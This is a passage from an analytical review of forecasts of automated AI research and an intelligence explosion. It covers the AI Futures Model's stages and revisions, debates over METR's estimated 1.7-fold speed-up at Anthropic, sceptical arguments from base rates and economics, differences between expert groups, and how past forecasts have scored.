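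The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. Automated coding lets the company run experiments sooner, but computing power soon limits how many it can run. Progress then depends more on how much the company learns from each experiment. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

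In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, taste improves too slowly for that. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, for example 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months. This corresponds to returns to research effort (r) of about 0.8, below the threshold of 1.

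The doublings became faster in 38% of the runs. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in the older *AI 2027* takeoff model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Runs without this feedback can still reach superintelligence because companies keep adding computing power, though some stall for a long time first.

The forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder have changed a good deal in a few months. The table combines figures from Kokotajlo and colleagues and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

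| Forecaster | Median before April 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs. By August, the forecasters largely agreed on how soon coding might be automated, with 10th percentiles within five months of one another. They still disagreed about how long it could take if progress is slower than expected, and their 90th percentiles were forty years apart.

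These dates also include judgements from outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the previous model and thought it had improved his forecast. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. His intuition was that the Automated Coder was at most five years away, but he trusted the model more.

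### Keeping only the runs that match 2026

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared the model's August forecasts with their estimate, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

They kept the existing model and its input ranges but discarded every run that did not match the speed-up of 1.7. The remaining runs had a median SAR date of February 2027. Fewer than forty in a thousand runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have reached that speed-up by November, so the date comes from an unusual group. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste was already good by September 2026, and its effect on progress was rising steeply.

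When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The November figure alone doesn't show how fast the speed-up was growing. In a run that goes from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November, the gain above 1 grows 14-fold in six months. In a run that goes from 1.2 to 1.7, it grows only 3.5-fold, so that run will usually take longer to reach a SAR.

Lifland and colleagues examined the model's inputs and structure for reasons it had assigned the November figure such a low probability. Their analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of the leading explanations they considered concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level.

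Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 in November, which is too low for AI alone to explain a 1.7-fold speed-up. That speed-up requires an uplift of about 2.6 across all research labour, including the choice of experiments, where AI helps less than it does with coding. Either uplift was already higher or growing faster than Kokotajlo thought, or something other than AI caused more of the acceleration at Anthropic.

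Filtering treats the 1.7 as a known fact, so it assumes the first explanation. A forecaster who trusted the August model would be more cautious. Suppose she started with the model's 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, and thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. She should then raise her probability to about 29%. She could justify a much higher figure only if she thought METR's evidence was stronger, or if she had never put much trust in the model's 4%.

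### A challenge to the 1.7

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI probably explains less of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no change in AI's help. If the pace of progress doubled, AI and all other causes would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments probably did grow faster than usual, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

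He also tests reports of very high uplift by working out what they would imply about the company's choices. His earlier analysis of the METR report assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that, if this were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this switch makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

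That figure is probably too low for AI's full effect. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the question measures the gain over an older AI rather than over no AI. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much. If the speed-up in November was closer to 1.1 or 1.2 than to 1.7, the same filter would keep very different runs and would justify moving the August dates only slightly earlier, if at all.

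His other objection concerns what happens after a SAR arrives. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as another stage of AI research, so any sign of faster research also moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this step, because AI may have to gather data from work outside AI research. METR's findings have no bearing on that dispute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. The filtered runs are therefore better evidence about a SAR than about the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

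### Guesses and assumed curves

The critics' broadest complaint is that these models turn guesses into precise-looking dates. The modellers largely agree that they rely on guesses. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive. It replies that forecasters who use no model make the same guesses without writing them down. It also suspects that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and its website lets readers replace any input they disagree with.

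This reply works less well when the shape of a curve, rather than an input, determines the result. In the original AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's version from December 2025, assuming that each doubling takes the same effort delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months would bring that date forward to 2030.

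Switching to coding uplift makes uncertainty about the shape of the curve matter less, but replaces much of it with uncertainty about the starting point.

Kwa's choice of a logistic curve also rules out full automation in his model, because the curve never reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding rises towards 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. He defends his own choice by arguing that once AI does more than half of the research, each further improvement should automate a constant fraction of what is left. If a few tasks remain unautomated for much longer than the rest, that assumption fails, and the last few per cent take longer than his model predicts.

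The two models also differ on how labour and compute combine. In Kwa's model, unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which Lifland finds implausible. Kwa replies that unlimited compute might well let developers find in months what would take people billions of years with today's compute. He adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the choice makes little difference to most runs.

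### Dates that nobody has tested

Neither model has passed a test against a past period of automated research. Kwa would like to run his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A model could fit the data from those years well and still be wrong about the feedback loop, because the loop had little effect then.

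The history of the AI Futures Project's models shows how much the structure matters. With median inputs, the forecasters' *AI 2027* model put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031, almost five years later, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than new evidence. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to the following causes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
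|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mainly the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included | 1 year |

The forecasters made their first correction partly to fix an assumption they had not noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast forever, with no allowance for research getting harder. The model also contained a programming error that overstated the effect of early AI systems. The group fixed these problems and moved its dates later. Eleven months after that, it moved them earlier again because of METR's report.

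Mowshowitz points out that in this kind of process, small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically. So although the calculation gives a median to the month, the real uncertainty is several years. The modellers do not claim otherwise. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not trust the model much on timelines, and even less on takeoff speeds, but that he trusted no other single method more.

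Kwa is somewhat reassured that his much simpler model leads to broadly similar conclusions, even without full automation of coding or superhuman taste. This shows that the AI Futures Model's result does not depend on its extra detail. But Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took some inputs from the same small group of forecasters, so both could share the same mistakes.

Naam wants forecasters to rely less on theory and more on companies' records of real AI work. Forecasters could use these records to measure how fast automation proceeds as models improve. They would still need to measure the difficulty exponent separately, because software can improve at the same rate whether many researchers work on hard problems or a few work on easier ones.

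## Prior beliefs, choice of experts and the record of past forecasts

Forecasters who have read the same evidence and understand the same models can still disagree by decades. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two Epoch AI researchers debate when AGI will arrive, and one of them thinks his dates may be the earliest on the staff and Ege Erdil's the latest. Erdil's median date at that time for US economic growth above 5% a year, presumably because of AGI, was about 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

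Much of the gap between two forecasts can come from what each forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion by 2029 a 2% chance and another gives it 30%. Both then read METR's November assessment of Anthropic and agree that its finding is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 9% and the second to 68%. The first would need about two more findings of the same strength to reach 68%.

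### Base rates and mechanisms

A forecaster who starts from base rates asks how often similar things have happened before. No major part of the economy has ever run without people. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) notes that if all human farm workers disappeared, agricultural output would still fall to zero, despite all the machines invented since the Middle Ages. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, even as electrification, computers and the internet spread.

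A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. After 100 years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 1%. The chance of one within the next two years is about 2%.

A forecaster who starts from the mechanism replies that no earlier technology could do research. Electric motors did not design better motors, so a century in which people did all the research is weak evidence about a period in which machines do it. The base rate also depends on the period chosen, and a longer record includes large accelerations, because growth was close to zero for most of history and rose sharply with industrialisation. But base rates allow for the possibility that a mechanism nobody has seen at work will fail at an unforeseen step.

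Few people in the current debate rely on base rates alone. Even Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is ten times what Laplace's rule gives. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, disagree mostly about how well the mechanism would work.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument from past technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications each proceed at their own speed. A new method may spread among researchers quickly, while hospitals and banks take years to reorganise their work around it. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

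The best reply is that an AI company is the first user of the models it invents. It can use a new model for research without waiting for a hospital to change its procedures, so slow adoption elsewhere delays the effects of an explosion more than the explosion itself. Adoption can also be fast outside the companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached an annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

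Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research is also messy work, which a good method alone does not automate. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between such work and well-specified tasks among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The companies can automate AI research soon if it is mostly like programming, but if it is more like managing the shop, the argument from slow applications also holds inside the companies.

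Narayanan and Kapoor also think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. This objection matters less for an explosion defined by the speed of progress, which does not require a system that surpasses people at everything. They describe their view as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They do not claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI they foresee, and they say they do not know what comes after it. Their essay therefore conflicts with forecasts of an explosion in the next few years but leaves open a later one.

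### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil (2025) reasoned from economic trends in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He estimated that people doing such work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past rate.

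Erdil expects growth to slow well before then. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. For AI, he considers it most plausible that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. The table shows how much depends on this figure if revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year:

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
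|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (the same dollar increase every year) | 127 years |

Erdil writes that any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. The table does not support this, because a mild slowdown adds only about three years.

He also doubted that software alone could speed up progress enough for the short timelines to hold, because research needs compute and real-world data as well as thought. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He thought AI would stay expensive to run. In early 2025 the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, roughly equal to world output per person. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, and he would not have been surprised to see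 it fall.

Events in 2026 went against this last expectation. Wiblin reports that in the first half of the year, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing eightfold a year, while the world's computing power was tripling each year. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December. This suggests each chip now produces more value. However, the two companies also took a growing share of the chips, and half a year is a short period for judging a twenty-year forecast.

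Erdil has since clearly moved towards shorter timelines, although his earlier and later forecasts do not define the events in quite the same way. His median for full automation is now 2040, about five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for the automation of remote work alone. He now gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, whereas he previously gave 10% over a period about five times as long.

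### Whether language models are the wrong path

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus base their doubts on the technology itself. Critics commonly say that language models lack a proper model of the physical world and cannot keep learning after training. Many researchers share some version of this doubt. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and 19% said that current methods are enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

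The best reply comes from the progress of coding agents. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, he compared the new ones to a "powerful alien tool". As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposedly missing abilities in between. Companies had used more data and compute, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step. Small gains in accuracy at each step matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

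Slips do not explain every failure, however. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb used at METR for tasks that AI completes half the time on average: AI always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. A critic can take the tasks it never completes as a sign that AI lacks certain abilities, while an optimist expects the next model to manage many of them.

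LeCun and Marcus had not changed their minds by September 2026. Karpathy reversed his view of how useful agents are, not of when AGI will arrive. Even if the critics are right about language models, an intelligence explosion could still come early, because language models that are good enough at AI research could help find the method that replaces them. To support a late date, the critics would also have to argue that the abilities language models lack are ones that AI research requires.

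### Who gets asked

Experts differ in what they can see and in what brought them to the subject:

| Group | Advantage | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | They see unreleased models and internal data | They gain from high expectations, and people who expect little from AI seldom join |
| AI researchers in general | They know the methods | Most cannot see the leading companies' newest work |
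| Economists | They know how past technologies affected growth | They may rely too much on a past without automated research |
| Superforecasters | They have good records on questions with known answers | Few have technical or inside knowledge |
| AI safety researchers | They follow the argument closely | Many chose the field because they expected powerful AI soon |

The choice of participants can move a survey's median forecast by about a decade. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of researchers and asked again when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A forecasting survey for 2025 used almost the same definition, but its 421 participants came mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected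 such machines by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The two surveys calculated their results differently, which may explain part of the twelve-year gap, but people who follow AI news out of concern about its dangers were also likely to give earlier dates.

The AI Impacts sample is probably skewed the other way. Only 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample under-represents people at the leading companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences it used to find researchers. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

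Economists and AI experts disagree less about how AI will develop than about its economic effects. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI in 2030. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the groups gave similar probabilities, with AI experts and the public somewhat more inclined to expect rapid progress and superforecasters less so. Disagreement within each group was large. Only the AI industry experts expected economic growth above 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly.

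Company staff and safety researchers can also disagree widely. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of this at around 6%. In 2026, Redwood Research revised its expectations towards faster progress in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It expected that by the end of that year AI would have a 50% chance of completing programming projects that would take people years or decades, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it expected AI to complete projects that would take people hours or days.

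Company staff also disagree among themselves. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports that people there and at Google DeepMind were sceptical of METR's finding. They pointed to the redactions and to Anthropic's spending on compute, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Their scepticism is not neutral either, since employees of Anthropic's competitors have their own reasons to doubt that it is ahead.

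Insiders' forecasts still deserve some weight. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the AI companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectation of some staff that it will be must count slightly in favour. Their view would count for more if outside experts had reached it independently. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano are married, that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that one co-author of its Anthropic assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work.

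Forecasts also differ because forecasters define the milestones differently. Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median date. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said that AI able to improve itself with little human help already exists, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Some of them were probably judging the same systems by different standards.

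### Dates set decades in advance

The oldest forecasts have a mixed record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 could still prove correct, as could the date of 2029 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose in 1999. Kurzweil reached his date by estimating the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second and calculating when computers could match it.

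Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts Kurzweil's reasoning from hardware with forecasts based on what AI could do when they were made. In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Generative AI, which learns from examples, proved them wrong. Reasoning from hardware has done better in this comparison, but Good also reasoned from first principles and his forecast failed, and people remember Vinge and Kurzweil partly because their forecasts have not yet failed.

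The AI Impacts surveys allow a more systematic check, because each asked about machines that outperform people at every task:

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These figures come from Portfolio. In AI Impacts' own 2023 results, the 2022 median is 2060. The median for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2116 in 2023 to 2098 in 2024.

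A careful forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that AI researchers reacted too slowly to progress. This evidence is limited because each survey had different respondents, and even unbiased forecasts would move the same way three times in a row a quarter of the time. We also can't tell from the record whether 2042 is still too late, or by how much.

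*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance or more of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Dwarkesh Patel writes that AI solved one in 2026. If that result stands, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 on a standard measure that squares the error, where lower is better. One question cannot discredit a forecaster who said 30%, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

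### The authors of AI 2027 change their minds, twice

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record of revisions, which Eli Lifland reconstructs in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026). Kokotajlo's early forecasts imply that his median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but by November 2020 it was close to 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards early dates or selected for expecting them. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after badly underestimating progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

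The table follows their medians after they published *AI 2027*. AGI here means TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | For Lifland, early results from a new model |
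| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and more useful coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Metaculus forecasts also moved later and then partly back. Newspapers overstated how much later Kokotajlo's forecast had moved. Several compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a later median, or presented Lifland's settings on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than three years in the nine months to January 2026.

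Kokotajlo also uses the scenario to forecast. He compares events with it, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to it, and adjusts the remaining dates. In April 2026 the group put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in August at 70–90%. Coding would be automated in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The same August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judges the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to have been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not consolidated its AI companies into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

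In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind the scenario. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of it. Research at Anthropic can hardly have changed that much in that time. Most of the difference must come from replacing the forecasters' own estimates with one based on METR's, so a grade for this part depends heavily on whose estimate the grader trusts.

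Kokotajlo's settings had given a speed-up of 1.7 a chance of under 4%. Events with a 4% chance happen once in 25 times, so one surprise does not prove overconfidence. The measured speed-up could also be too high. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the rate of progress of its own models. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to believe what the companies were saying about their own pace. Whatever the reason, the group's central date moved by several years and back within 19 months, so its next median could easily move by a few years too.

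### Scores for a single year

Short forecasts are easier to grade. The 421 participants in the 2025 survey answered these questions, among others, about the end of that year:

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
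| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, except on cybersecurity, where participants underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. They expected about three times as much public concern as surveys found. They also expected only half the actual revenue, which is the most striking error because they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. An out-of-date starting value explains part of that error. The rest is evidence against the view that businesses adopt AI slowly, but it is not evidence that AI can improve itself.

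Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task only after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI explains that a large difference is unlikely because forecasters with late dates may expect slow progress on benchmarks, or may expect fast progress but think it matters little for real work. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about what benchmark progress means for real work. A FrontierMath score of 41% fits both their views, and a score of 20% or 60% would have done little to show which of them was right.

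For the same reason, a good score for one year is only limited support for a forecast of takeoff. Cotra came third in the survey, so her judgement of benchmarks deserves to be taken seriously. But her later warning that some evidence naively points to extreme superintelligence within a year depends on how strong the feedback loop is, which none of the survey's questions tested. Ramez Naam, a sceptic, makes the same distinction. He says the forecasters he criticises have in many cases been "stunningly accurate", but he still rejects their dates for superintelligence.
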